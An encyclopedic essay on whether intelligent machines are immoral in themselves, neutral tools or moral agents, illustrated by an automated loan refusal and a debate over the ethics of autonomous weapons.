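# Are intelligent machines immoral in themselves, or moral agents like humans?

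## What it means to call a machine immoral, neutral or a moral agent

Philosophers of technology and computer ethicists ask whether words such as "good", "wrong" and "responsible" apply to machines, and if so, whether they apply in the same way as to people. Intelligent machines here are machines or programs that select their own outputs or actions based on what they take in. They range from a program that scores loan applicants to an AI agent that carries out long tasks on a computer. Some thinkers hold that technology, or certain machines, are bad in themselves. Others hold that machines are tools with no morality of their own, so only their makers and users do right or wrong. A third view is that some machines are moral agents, whose own actions can be right or wrong.

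Whether machines are moral agents affects who is accountable for the harm they cause. The philosopher Véliz (2021) points out in *Moral zombies* that if algorithms are not moral agents, somebody else needs to take responsibility for what they do. If they are moral agents, people should presumably treat them as such, which might mean suing them, jailing them and granting them rights.

### One refused loan

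Lending is a good test case because it needs no futuristic machine. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), an essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives it as an example of a decision that would be easy to automate: gather the applicant's details, file a credit report, and decide based on her FICO score, a widely used American credit rating. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that public bodies in several countries already let computer systems handle much of the work of issuing decisions on student loans, benefits and speeding tickets. The officials whom citizens meet at these bodies have little opportunity to question or change the result.

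Suppose a bank runs a program that uses the record of past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay. The bank earns 1,000 dollars on a loan that is repaid and loses 9,000 on one that is not. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the bank can expect to profit only when 1,000 × *p* is greater than 9,000 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.9, so the managers set the cut-off there. A woman applies for a loan to buy a van for her business. She has paid her rent on time for ten years but has little record of borrowing, and the program estimates her probability of repayment at 0.88 and refuses her. No employee looks at the case. She would have repaid the loan, and without it she has to give up the business.

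Those who think that such programs are bad in themselves object to the kind of thing the program is. They might say, for instance, that grading people by their expected profit to a lender degrades them no matter who does it, and that a lower cut-off would not fix this. Those who think the program is a neutral tool say that it did nothing right or wrong, because it only computed one number and compared it with another. In their view, if anyone wronged the applicant, it was the people who chose the data, set the cut-off and left no employee to check the result. Those who think the program is a moral agent say that the refusal was a wrong act and that the program committed it, whatever the bank's staff may also have done.

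The disagreement is clearer when things go well. If the program instead scores the same woman at 0.93 and lends her the money, someone who thinks the program is bad in itself will think it exactly as bad as before. Someone who thinks it is a neutral tool will give it no credit, just as they gave it no blame. But someone who thinks it is a moral agent should now say that it did the right thing, because whatever can act wrongly can also act rightly.

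### "Immoral" and "amoral"

A machine is immoral in itself if it is bad or wrong regardless of who uses it and for what purpose. It is amoral if, like a stone, it is neither good nor bad because moral standards do not apply to it. Nothing can be both, since calling the loan program bad means judging it by a moral standard. Harm alone does not show whether a machine is immoral or amoral. Véliz notes that hurricanes do harm without any agency behind them, and the people harmed have no moral complaint against the hurricane.

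In ordinary speech, people still confuse being immoral with being morally neutral. "That program has no morals" sounds like an accusation, but it literally means that the program has no moral standards to break, which is what those who see machines as neutral tools believe. Someone who complains that a machine turned the applicant down "without a conscience" usually means to condemn the machine. But if it has no conscience because it is a mere device, they have to condemn something else, most obviously the bank.

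The idea that machines are amoral comes from traditional moral philosophy, which grouped them with nature as things that behave mechanically and from necessity, and therefore excluded both from morality. In her 2006 article *Computer systems*, the philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson traces this grouping to Descartes's doctrine of mechanism. She thinks it hides the fact that people designed computers, unlike stones, and could have designed them differently.

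"Immoral" is also ambiguous, which affects how to read the choice between immoral machines and moral agents. People apply the word both to things, such as a weapon, and to conduct, such as a lie. If the loan program *acted* immorally, then it is a moral agent, only a bad one, as a thief is. "Moral" in "moral agent" means "open to moral judgement", not "morally good", so a machine could be both immoral and a moral agent. It could also be bad without being an agent. Johnson's example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a war and that kills a child many years later. The mine is not a moral agent in her view, yet she calls landmines "far from neutral".

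Calling a machine bad in itself is also a much stronger claim than objecting to its results. A critic can object that the program refuses too many creditworthy people and still accept that a charity might use it to find borrowers whom banks overlook. Someone who thinks the program is bad in itself has to say, at least, that something is wrong with the charity's use too. Philosophers who have written against technology often don't make this stronger claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, most of the founding figures judged technology's influence on thought and culture negatively, but that did not commit them to naming technology itself as the main cause. For Martin Heidegger, technology's grip on modern society was a symptom of something deeper. Later scholars in the same tradition moved towards a more neutral view.

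For these reasons, the scholarly debate on the moral status of AI tends to contrast the view that machines are morally neutral tools with the view that they are moral agents on a par with humans. Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who treated human and technological agency as symmetrical, held the second view. Most of the argument is about whether machines belong in morality at all, rather than whether they are evil. Most people hold neither view. Most philosophers of technology seem to think that technologies are value-laden, which does not imply that they are agents.

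### Agents, patients and blame

A moral agent is something whose actions can themselves be morally right or wrong. A moral patient is something that others can wrong. In the loan case, the applicant is the patient, and the dispute is over whether the program is an agent, as the bank's managers are. Something can be a patient without being an agent. For example, people can wrong a newborn baby, but the baby cannot yet wrong anyone.

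Much writing on "moral standing" or "moral status" asks whether people owe anything to a robot, which is a question about moral patients. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, uses the terms for both patients and agents. He sets out the standard argument for giving an entity either status: the entity has a certain property, such as the capacity to suffer; anything with that property has a certain moral status; therefore the entity has that status. He doubts both premises, because nobody can observe another being's inner states directly and nobody has an authoritative list of which properties count. His examples are people who stroke and talk to Paro, a care robot in the shape of a baby seal, while knowing that it is a machine. Whether anyone can mistreat Paro is a question about patients. The question here is whether machines themselves act well or badly. The loan program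 raises only this question, since hardly anyone would think that the bank wrongs the program by deleting it.

A technology is value-laden if its design favours some values over others, no matter who uses it. The cut-off of 0.9 arguably fits this definition. If the program's estimates are accurate, 88 out of every 100 applicants with the woman's score would have repaid, but the program refuses all 100, which protects the bank from the 12 who would not. Any lender that uses this cut-off puts avoiding its own losses ahead of lending to those 88 people, even if no one at the firm has thought about it. A defender of neutrality will answer that this preference belongs to the managers who chose the cut-off.

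A person is morally responsible for an act when it is fair to praise or blame them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, most analyses require that the person had some control over the outcome, could know and consider what might follow, and was free to choose. The clerk who passes on the bank's refusal had no control over it. The programmer helped to cause it but could not have foreseen this applicant. The managers are most to blame, because they knew that a cut-off of 0.9 would shut out many people who would repay, and chose it anyway. If the system were so complex that its own makers could not predict its workings, even the managers might have an excuse. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control what such machines do, the less reasonable it is to hold those people responsible. He called the result a responsibility gap,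 meaning a harm for which no human can fairly be blamed.

The word "accountable" has two senses in this debate. The APA's essay reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which reads "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. There "accountable" means answerable, which is close to morally responsible. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in an influential 2004 article, call a thing accountable if it is the source of a good or bad act, whether or not anyone can blame it. They compare machines with dogs. A dog may ruin the furniture or find a person whom rescuers could not, and its owner corrects or rewards it without supposing that it is morally responsible. Similarly, engineers can modify or delete a program that behaves badly. Floridi and Sanders's view that computers can be accountable is therefore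 mostly compatible with the IBM slide. The rest of this report uses the word in Floridi and Sanders's sense.

### Five positions

Johnson complained that the debate forces participants to claim either that computers are moral agents or that they are not moral. She argued that denying that computers are agents is different from denying that they have moral importance or moral character. She denies that they are agents, chiefly because they have no mental state of intending to act, but she still counts them as "moral entities".

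Some enthusiasm for machine agency may rest on the same false choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on technology, people who call technologies moral agents often mean only that technologies are not neutral. This conflates the ideas that a technology carries values, that it shapes what people do, and that it meets the conditions for agency. Someone could accept the two weaker ideas about the loan program and still deny that it is an agent.

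The word "agent" is also ambiguous. It can mean merely something that performs a task on another's behalf, as an estate agent does, and Johnson observes that the phrase "artificial moral agent" leaves it unclear whether more than that is meant. James Moor's classification, which Véliz describes as dominant in the AI literature, uses the word even more broadly. His *ethical impact agents* are systems whose behaviour has ethical consequences, which includes the loan program. The program would be an *implicit ethical agent* if its designers had built ethical safeguards into it, as the makers of cash machines do. An *explicit ethical agent* would identify an ethical problem and work out an answer for itself, for instance by recognising that a thin credit file is no sign of dishonesty and that the cut-off is unfair to people who have one. A *full ethical agent* would do all this and also have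 consciousness, intentionality and free will. People who believe that tools are neutral, or that design carries values, can accept the first two categories. The dispute is about the other two, which Véliz argues are really one, since in her view nothing can act for ethical reasons unless it can feel.

Without the forced choice there are at least five positions.

| Position | What the loan program is | Verdict on the refusal |
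|---|---|---|
| Bad in itself | A bad kind of thing, whoever runs it and for whatever end | One more effect of something that nobody should have built |
| Neutral | A tool with no values in it | The bank's people did wrong, or nobody did |
| Value-laden without agency | A thing whose design favours some values over others, but which performs no moral acts | People did wrong, and the design deserves moral criticism as well as its use |
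| Agent without a mind | A source of good and bad acts that needs no feelings or intentions | The program did wrong and needs correcting, but blaming it makes no sense |
| Agent like a human | Something with the mental states and the freedom that human action requires | The program did wrong and may deserve blame |

Some of these positions are compatible. A value-laden program can be bad in itself if the values in its design are so bad that no use could redeem it. Neutrality rules this out because it denies that there are any values in the machine. The two accounts of agency define an agent differently, and a loan program could meet the looser standard while falling far short of the stricter one. Few philosophers would put any existing machine in the last row, since most agree that current computers are not moral agents if that would mean holding them morally responsible. But some defend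 the possibility, such as Christian List, who argued in 2025 that nothing in principle prevents some AI systems from eventually qualifying as moral agents.

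## The argument that technology is bad in itself

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on technology, philosophers mostly viewed technology positively from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627) until well into the nineteenth century. The entry dates the turn toward suspicion from Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that bans all machines and makes owning one a capital crime. Its people fear that constant improvement will produce a race of machines that replaces humankind.

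Three later arguments come closest to showing that technology, or AI in particular, is bad in itself. The French social theorist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that the modern pursuit of efficiency has escaped human control. The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that some technologies bring a certain form of power with them. Dan McQuillan argued in *Resisting AI* (2022) that AI as companies and states now build it works by domination. None of these claims means that machines are evil, so each reconstruction below adds a moral premise that the critic may not have accepted.

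To test whether a technology is bad in itself, one can imagine it with a different owner, different data and a different use, and ask whether the harm would remain. If it would not, the harm is not inherent in the technology, even if it is typical or nearly universal at present.

Suppose a charity ran the loan program that refused the woman a loan for her van, with a grant to cover its losses, and set the cut-off at 0.85. If 100 people with her score of 0.88 borrow, 88 of them repay and bring in 88,000 dollars, while 12 default and cost 108,000. The charity loses 20,000 dollars but makes 88 good loans that the bank would have refused. Or suppose the bank adds rent payments to its data and the program now rates her at 0.93. In both cases she gets her van, and a program still makes the decision.

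A harm that remains after all such changes does not prove that the technology is bad overall. Surgery always involves cutting people, whoever does it, but the benefit can justify the harm. The critic also has to show that no use could make up for the harm.

### Ellul on technique

By "technique" Ellul means much more than machinery. *Technique and Control*, a study of his sociology, explains it as the rational methods that people develop to reach an organisation's goals as efficiently as current knowledge allows. The machine is the purest example, but an army's supply system is technique too, and so are advertising and bureaucracy. A credit score would be an obvious modern case. One can put the argument like this:

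1. In every field people look for the most efficient means to their ends, and once they find it they adopt it, whatever tradition, beauty or morality would have recommended.
2. Each technical advance makes others possible and creates problems that people solve with more technique, so the whole process grows without anyone steering it.
3. The good and bad effects of technique come together, and a society cannot keep only the good ones.
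4. Something that crowds out every value but efficiency, that nobody controls and whose bad effects nobody can remove, is bad whoever uses it and for whatever end.
5. Therefore technique is bad in itself.

Ellul calls the process in the first premise automatism. Experts measure the results of the available methods, and the measurements determine which one is adopted, so the person who "chooses" only records the result. He illustrates the loss of other values with the ornaments manufacturers once put on early industrial goods, such as cast-iron flowers on sewing machines and iron bulls' heads on tractors. He thought people treated ideals such as liberty and justice similarly in modern political and economic institutions, honouring them at the start and abandoning them when they got in the way.

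The car shows how technique might grow by itself. *Technique and Control* describes how cars brought Americans great mobility, along with sprawl, pollution and accidents, and how Americans then built more highways, which often led to more congestion. Thousands of people contribute small improvements to such a system, but no one decides their combined effect. Ellul concluded that technical progress within a society is irreversible unless the society collapses.

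To test whether technology's bad effects can be separated from it, Ellul imagined a new machine that makes a factory more productive and puts hundreds of people out of work. A capitalist owner dismisses them and trusts that they will eventually find other jobs. A socialist state finds them jobs at once, but in another part of the country, far from their families and friends. Ellul considered both outcomes inhumane because both treat people as things to move around as the economy requires, so changing the owner in his example does not remove the harm.

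But those are only two possible owners. A workers' cooperative might keep everyone on for shorter hours, or put off buying the machine until some members retired. Ellul could reply that a more efficient rival would drive the cooperative out of business. That is probably true in many markets, but then the harm depends on competition, which governments can restrain, for example by limiting working hours in all firms. Ellul also admitted that capitalists often hold back efficient inventions, through patents or because they have not yet paid for their old machines. If owners can delay a machine to protect their profits, a society could presumably delay one to protect its workers. Ellul expected technique to overcome the limits that capitalism sets, but that is a historical forecast and does not follow from what technique is.

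His example of policing is harder to answer. Police adopt phone taps and files on suspects to catch criminals, and these methods work better the more people they cover. Ellul therefore expected the police to end up watching everyone, in democracies as well as dictatorships, without any tyrant planning it. *Technique and Control* describes phone tracking and facial recognition as consistent with his prediction. A change of government might not help much, since every government wants to solve crimes, but limiting how the police may use these methods would help. Courts and parliaments could require a warrant for each search, even though the police would lose some efficiency and would no doubt object.

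The claim that nobody controls technique also weakens the moral complaint, because technique would then be like Véliz's hurricanes, harmful but amoral. Ellul himself seems not to have wanted to condemn technology itself. The introduction to *Technique and Control* quotes the journalist Andrew Nikiforuk, who writes that Ellul did not regard technology as inherently evil. Premise 4 is therefore an addition for readers who want to conclude from Ellul's work that technology is bad in itself.

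### Heidegger on revealing

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger also wrote about technology as a single phenomenon. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he accepts the ordinary view that technology is a means to an end, but he thinks it misses what matters most. He calls technology a way of revealing, meaning a way in which things show up for people as one sort of thing rather than another. For example, the Rhine still shows up as a river when an old wooden bridge crosses it, but a hydroelectric plant makes it show up as a supplier of water power. Even tourists who come for the scenery find a river that the holiday industry offers as an attraction.

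Heidegger calls things that people see in this way "standing reserve", a stock available for use. He calls the whole outlook *Gestell*, translated as "enframing". At the bank, the applicant appears as a 0.88, or as an expected loss of 200 dollars. Even a kind clerk looking at the same screen would see the same thing. Heidegger feared that people would come to see one another, and finally themselves, only in this way, and would forget that there had been any other way.

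He calls this outlook a danger, but he does not call technology evil. He says that technology is not demonic, and that people who curse it as the devil's work are no freer of it than those who press on with it blindly. In a 1955 speech he recommended using technical devices while staying free to let go of them, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought them evil. He also denies that technology is neutral, and says that people are most at its mercy when they believe it is.

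By this test, the danger does not depend on who owns the power station, because a new owner would not change how the river shows up. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Heidegger traced the danger to a mistaken attitude towards Being (roughly, what it means for anything to exist) that had been spreading for almost 25 centuries. The danger therefore does not come from the turbines either. If he is right, people could in principle recover from the attitude without demolishing the power station, and demolishing it would not necessarily rid them of the attitude.

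### Winner on technologies that need a form of power

Winner's argument is about particular technologies rather than technology as a whole, which makes it easier to defend. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) he distinguishes technologies whose design happens to settle a political question, as low bridges can by keeping buses off a road, from technologies that he calls inherently political. The argument about the latter goes as follows:

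1. Some technologies cannot work, or can work only with difficulty, unless people organise power in a particular way.
2. Anyone who adopts such a technology has to accept that form of power with it.
3. In some cases that form of power is bad, and nothing the technology does makes up for it.
4. Therefore some technologies are bad, whoever adopts them and for whatever end.

Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb. Any state that has one, democratic or not, needs a centralised and rigid chain of command so that nobody sets it off without permission. Friedrich Engels made a similar argument against the anarchists in the 1870s, saying that a cotton mill needs fixed hours and someone with the authority to settle disputes, even if the workers own it. Engels didn't think this was a reason to do without cotton mills, and Winner leaves open whether the form of power that comes with a technology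 is bad.

Winner also describes a weaker relation, in which a technology suits a form of power without requiring it. Supporters of solar power said it suited a decentralised and democratic society, because a household or village can run its own panels. Raman (2021), in *Can Renewable Energy Artifacts have a Global Politics?*, calls Winner's observation about wind and solar power "prescient". She also notes that the International Energy Agency, which was set up to secure oil supplies for countries of the global North, now works closely with its renewable counterpart. This suggests that solar power suits large organisations too.

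The bomb requires a chain of command whoever owns it, so it passes the test that Ellul's factory machine failed. But the chain of command may not be what makes the bomb bad, since a bomb without one would be worse. Among intelligent machines, the loan program hardly requires any particular form of power, and a credit union could run it on one computer under rules that its members vote on. Large language models, the systems trained on text that underlie current chatbots, fit Winner's argument better. Training the biggest ones takes so much hardware that only large organisations can do it, although many people can run a finished model if its makers release it. A public body could own the hardware instead of a company, but it would still be a large body with a few experts in charge. Training the largest models may therefore almost inherently concentrate power, though not necessarily in private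 hands.

### AI as companies and states now build it

McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, does not object to machines in general. He objects to AI as a combination of statistical methods, institutions and beliefs, which he calls an apparatus. Other critics add objections to how developers obtain their data and labour. Together, their case for refusing AI runs roughly like this:

1. AI as now built finds statistical patterns in records of the past, and institutions use those patterns to sort people.
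2. The records come from unequal societies, so the sorting repeats the inequality and does most harm to those with the least power to object.
3. Developers build these systems with writing and images that they took without asking, with badly paid labour and with a great deal of energy.
4. It is wrong to build or use anything that depends on domination or extraction.
5. Therefore AI as now built is wrong, whoever uses it and for whatever end.

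McQuillan connects the sorting with austerity. When a government has less to hand out than people need, a program that ranks claimants by risk makes the rationing look like a technical result. Officials can then refuse people without having to defend the decision. He wants workers' and people's councils to resist such systems and decide what should replace them.

Olivia Guest and colleagues (2025), in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, apply similar reasoning to universities. They compare AI products with tobacco and the combustion engine, which societies took up eagerly and later regretted. They think universities should be free to reject such products to protect critical thinking and scientific integrity from the industry's marketing. As the title suggests, their complaint is mainly about how universities adopt the technology and under whose pressure, so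 someone could agree with them and still think that other people could build and use it well.

Developers could avoid much of the extraction. They could train models on text whose authors had agreed to its use, pay data labelers properly and buy clean power. The models would probably be smaller and more expensive, but they would work in the same way. Critics can fairly answer that this possibility does not excuse the models that exist today. But using those models can be wrong because of how they were made, without the technology being wrong in itself.

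Judging people by statistical pattern is harder to remove through reform. The loan program has no information about the woman's character, only about how people with similar files behaved, and this would be true whoever owned it and whatever data it used. But doctors do something similar when they prescribe a drug because it helped other patients with the same condition, and few people would call that domination. The pattern was harmful at the bank because the managers let it decide, with nobody to hear her side. A charity that used the pattern to find people to invite for an interview would not wrong any of them.

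McQuillan could say that a system with willing contributors, fair pay and a people's council in charge would no longer be AI in his sense. If the institutions are part of the apparatus, changing them replaces the apparatus instead of improving it. This makes the domination inherent, but only because his definition includes the institutions. People who reject his definition can still agree with him about what to do now, since they can justify a boycott by showing that the products on offer are bad, without showing that every possible AI would be.

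### Objections and replies

Some philosophers deny that "technology" can be judged as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that critics in the tradition of Ellul and Heidegger tended to treat technology as a "black box", a single thing whose workings they did not examine. Andrew Feenberg, himself a critic of technology, argues that it has no fixed essence because users and political movements keep changing what it is. His best-known example is Minitel, a network of terminals that the French telephone service distributed in the 1980s so that people could look up information. Many people used it to chat with strangers instead. Peter-Paul Verbeek studies how particular devices change what people perceive and do. An ultrasound scan presents the fetus as a possible patient and gives the parents decisions that earlier parents never faced, a moral effect that is not obviously bad. Reason's *The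 Technological Society*, a hostile review of Ellul's book, says that the term "technique" is too elastic to distinguish from tradition.

Ellul answered the objection that technologies are too varied to judge together. He held that radios, petrol engines, office buildings and newspapers, unlike anything in nature, were all rationally designed by people as means to an end. That may well be true, but being a rational and artificial means is not a fault, as the example of water purification shows.

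Water purification also illustrates the simplest objection, that many devices plainly do good. Ellul's defenders reply that he was never talking about single devices. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, describes a 1962 conference in Santa Barbara at which experts discussed a paper of Ellul's. According to Matlack, Ellul claimed that the technical complex as a whole has outgrown human control, even if people can govern individual technologies. Listing good devices does not refute that claim. But if the bad effects come from the complex, Ellul's argument cannot show that an individual machine, such as a loan program, is bad in itself. Similarly, each driver in a traffic jam can control their own car although nobody controls the jam, and the jam is not evidence that something is wrong with each car.

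Marx would have blamed the owners, since he did not condemn the steam engine or the spinning mill for the vices of capitalism, and he expected workers to take over the factories and run them for everyone's benefit. Ellul replies that a factory machine can harm workers under either system. Winner would add that some machines limit which institutions are possible, and McQuillan that AI and the institutions that use it have grown together. The history of industry mostly supports Marx on this point. *Technique and Control* says that workers in early industry worked twelve-hour days in terrible conditions, and it credits reform movements and labour unions, among others, with later bringing shorter days and better nutrition. Factories kept their machines while the hours fell, so the machines did not make the long hours necessary. Winner's point still holds for the bomb, because no labour union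 or parliament could make it safe to keep the bomb without a chain of command.

### "Never neutral" without being evil

*Magnifica Humanitas*, a May 2026 encyclical (a papal letter setting out Catholic teaching), denies that technology is inherently evil but calls it "never neutral", which may look contradictory.

The two statements would conflict only if everything had to be either neutral or evil. The claim that technology is not inherently evil means that being a technology does not make a thing bad. The claim that it is never neutral means that every actual technology favours something, whether good or bad. Similarly, every newspaper has an editorial outlook, but that does not make every newspaper corrupt. With a cut-off of 0.9 the loan program favours the bank's balance sheet, and with a cut-off of 0.85 it favours applicants whom other lenders overlook, so neither version is neutral,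 though at most one is unjust.

Someone who accepts both statements denies that technology in general is evil, but can still think that one kind of technology, such as a weapon that chooses its own targets, is wrong in itself, whoever uses it.

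## The argument that some machines are wrong in themselves

Lawyers call an act *malum in se* (plural *mala in se*) if it is wrong in itself, and *malum prohibitum* if it is wrong only because a law forbids it. Murder is *malum in se*, because it would be wrong even if no law forbade it. Driving on the left in France is *malum prohibitum*, because it would be fine if the French changed the rule.

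Someone who applies this distinction to machines can argue, more narrowly than Ellul or McQuillan, that a few kinds of machine, or a few tasks people hand to machines, are wrong in themselves, even if most machines are harmless. A legal ban doesn't prove that something is wrong in itself, since governments also forbid things merely because they are dangerous or hard to police.

The main example is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Suppose a commander launches an armed drone over a valley to attack any enemy fighter that its software detects. An hour later the software classifies a man as a fighter, and the drone kills him. The commander knew nothing about this man. The dispute is over whether she acted wrongly even if he was an enemy fighter and the attack broke no law of war.

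### Wallach's proposal

In *Terminating the Terminator* (2013), the American ethicist Wendell Wallach argues that it is *malum in se*, or wrong in itself, for machines to pick targets and start using force. He puts this in the same category as rape and the use of biological weapons. He says machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, feel no empathy and cannot weigh civilian deaths against a military gain, and that no one can hold a machine responsible for what it does. He wanted President Obama to sign an order declaring that deliberate attacks by fully autonomous weapons already violate the law of war, and he expected NATO to follow.

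Wallach developed the proposal in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), where he asks that a member of the armed forces authorise each killing as it happens, rather than only approve a target in advance. He imagines soldiers loading Big Dog, a walking robot, with explosives and sending it to a military outpost. By the time it arrives, the outpost has become a makeshift hospital, and the robot blows up because nobody checked the target again. The robot needs hardly any intelligence to do this, and Wallach admits that a cruise missile in flight raises much the same problem.

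Only some of Wallach's reasons support the claim that these weapons are wrong in themselves. One reason is that machines mistake farmers for fighters, which better sensors and software might fix. Their lack of empathy and responsibility is a more fundamental problem, but Wallach accepts that the debate would reopen if robots ever became ethical actors that people could hold responsible. He also allows exceptions. Israel's Iron Dome hardly conflicts with his principle, because it shoots down unmanned missiles. But he thinks people would probably also accept autonomous weapons that protect refugees, and those might kill human attackers. Nobody makes a similar exception for rape, so he seems to be defending a very strong presumption against autonomous weapons rather than an absolute ban.

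### Rules and reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for objections to killer robots that no improvement in technology could remove and that would not also apply to driverless cars. They offer two. The philosopher John Danaher explains the one about rules in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. According to this argument, a machine runs on instructions, so it can make moral judgements only if someone can reduce moral judgement to instructions. But any moral code, however subtle, will eventually give an answer that a decent person can see is wrong, so a machine cannot make moral judgements.

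A rule to attack anyone who carries a rifle shows the difficulty. Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Programmers could add an exception for these men, but they would also need one for unconscious wounded soldiers, who may look to a sensor just like soldiers lying in ambush. It is not obvious where the list of exceptions would end.

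Danaher replies that programmers do not have to write the rules. A machine-learning program finds patterns in a large number of examples. Large language models learn this way, and they can apply a word such as "cruel" to new cases without being given a definition. This may still fall short of moral judgement, but not because nobody could write out the rules.

Purves and colleagues' other objection applies even to a machine that picks exactly the targets a just soldier would. They argue that it would not pick them for the right reasons, because it has no beliefs or attitudes about what counts as a reason. They compare it with a racist who obeys every rule in a just war but fights for the chance to kill people he hates, and with a sociopath who kills only lawful targets but cannot see why the law matters. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, and the drone over the valley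 is at best like the sociopath.

Purves and colleagues argue that the lack of right reasons always counts against using an autonomous weapon, but that fewer mistakes could outweigh it, so they do not call for an absolute ban. They discuss a landmine with sensors good enough to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. It would have a fault that an ordinary mine lacks, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but they concede that it would be a moral improvement in sparing civilians. "Wrong in itself" can mean that something always counts against an act or that nobody may ever do it, and they defend only the first claim.

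### Soldiers without a conscience

Some soldiers are sociopaths, and people do not normally say that such a soldier commits murder when he shoots a lawful target. If lacking the right reasons does not make his shot wrong, it is unclear why it would make a machine's shot wrong. Purves and colleagues answer that failing to screen out a few sociopaths is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to war. That is true, but it explains why the policy is wrong better than it explains why a single shot is wrong.

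*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses the comparison with soldiers to argue against Purves and his colleagues. A machine cannot act for the right reasons, but it also cannot act for the wrong ones, such as hatred or revenge. Ordinary troops will probably act for the right reasons, but some will not. The paper argues that it is better to send the machine, and that only an ideal army would be preferable in this respect.

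People may also fear a sociopathic soldier mainly because of what he might do when nobody is watching. Engineers might rule this out in a drone, although Wallach doubts that any army could test such complex systems thoroughly. If engineers succeeded, the drone would resemble a soldier who always behaves well without caring about doing right. Such a soldier is unsettling, but it is less clear that he wrongs the people he lawfully shoots.

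### Fewer war crimes

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks that robots could follow the laws of war better than people do. According to Sparrow, Arkin expects them to have better sensors, to combine information faster and to be free of fear and anger. A robot can also be put at more risk while it confirms a target. Arkin bases his low opinion of human conduct in war mainly on a 2006 US Army medical study of troops in Iraq. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, which takes his side, calls the number of war crimes that soldiers admitted to, or saw and did not report, "staggering".

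Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who hits the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and sees badly, and a machine with no moral judgement that hits the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier makes 15 more mistakes than the machine. It would be hard to tell the families of the people killed by those extra mistakes that the soldier's better judgement made up for their loss.

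Sparrow thinks this is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. He should kill none, and neither should a machine. This seems right about the soldier, but less convincing about a commander who must send either soldiers or drones and knows which will kill more civilians. Sparrow accepts that machines might become more reliable than people at identifying submarines, aircraft or tanks in areas with few civilians. He doubts they will do so in towns in the foreseeable future, because a machine there would have to understand what people are doing and why.

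Arkin's argument alone cannot refute the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. People who think poison gas is wrong in itself would not change their minds if a new gas killed fewer civilians than shelling does. But if Arkin is right that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, opponents of these weapons would be accepting extra civilian deaths for the sake of a principle, so they need to explain why the principle matters so much.

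### Misselhorn on delegating the decision to kill

The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn gives three explanations. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2022), she accepts for the sake of argument that killing in war can be permissible, and she thinks a machine could be a moral agent in a limited sense. But she holds that people should not leave decisions about life and death to machines.

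Misselhorn also argues that killing in war is permissible only if someone is responsible for it, and that an autonomous weapon may leave a responsibility gap, as Robert Sparrow argued in 2007. Arkin has designed software to prevent this. An operator accepts responsibility in advance by entering a name and duty number, and can call off any attack. Misselhorn answers that accepting responsibility does not give the operator real control. The operator may have only the information the system supplies, and people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then stepping in within seconds.

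The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus makes the argument from human agency. Suppose a soldier has a naked enemy in his sights. The laws of war allow him to fire, but he may see a fellow human being and hold back, whereas a machine would shoot. Leveringhaus thinks this ability to hold back is valuable in itself. But mercy can be misplaced. If killing a bank robber is the only way to save his hostage, someone who spares him out of compassion may fail the hostage. Misselhorn accepts that if soldiers had a moral duty to kill, Leveringhaus's argument would fail, because nobody should depart from a strict duty.

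She therefore adds an argument from moral duty, which she considers the most fundamental. She says that killing in war is at most permitted, never a duty. Arkin wants his weapons to fire only when they are obliged to, and he bases this obligation on military necessity, such as the need to attack an enemy convoy. Misselhorn objects that duty does not come in degrees, while Arkin himself recognises five degrees of necessity. She also objects that a single convoy hardly ever decides a war. If killing is always optional, a person has to choose it and take responsibility for the choice.

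Her point about degrees does not settle the matter, because illness also comes in degrees, and a doctor still has a duty to treat a patient who is ill enough. A soldier who can stop a convoy on its way to massacre a village probably has a duty to stop it, even by killing. Misselhorn's argument fits the ordinary killing of enemy soldiers better than it fits cases like this. Even for ordinary killing, Arkin could reply that the commander who launched the drone made the choice.

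### Who does the killing

Sparrow tries to explain what is missing when a commander chooses only in this general way. He borrows Thomas Nagel's idea that, even in war, whatever one person does to another should be aimed at him as a person. A soldier who considers whether the man on the track is a fighter acknowledges that the man may have a right not to be shot. When the drone selects the man, nobody considers whether he is a fighter.

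But Sparrow sees that the argument is strongest if the drone does the killing. If the drone is only the commander's means of killing, as a rifle would be, she killed the man. Gunners who shell a trench also know nothing about the individuals in it. Sparrow then relies on what using such a weapon expresses about the enemy, which depends partly on convention, as the meaning of an insult does. He thinks this is still enough to justify a ban. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters so much whether a person or a machine kills a combatant.

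Others judge only the person who delegates. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes Burri, who argued in 2018 that such a weapon need not be good at moral reasoning, as long as a conscientious officer uses it only where it can recognise permissible targets. An officer acts badly by releasing it over a crowded town, but perhaps not by releasing it against warships on an empty sea.

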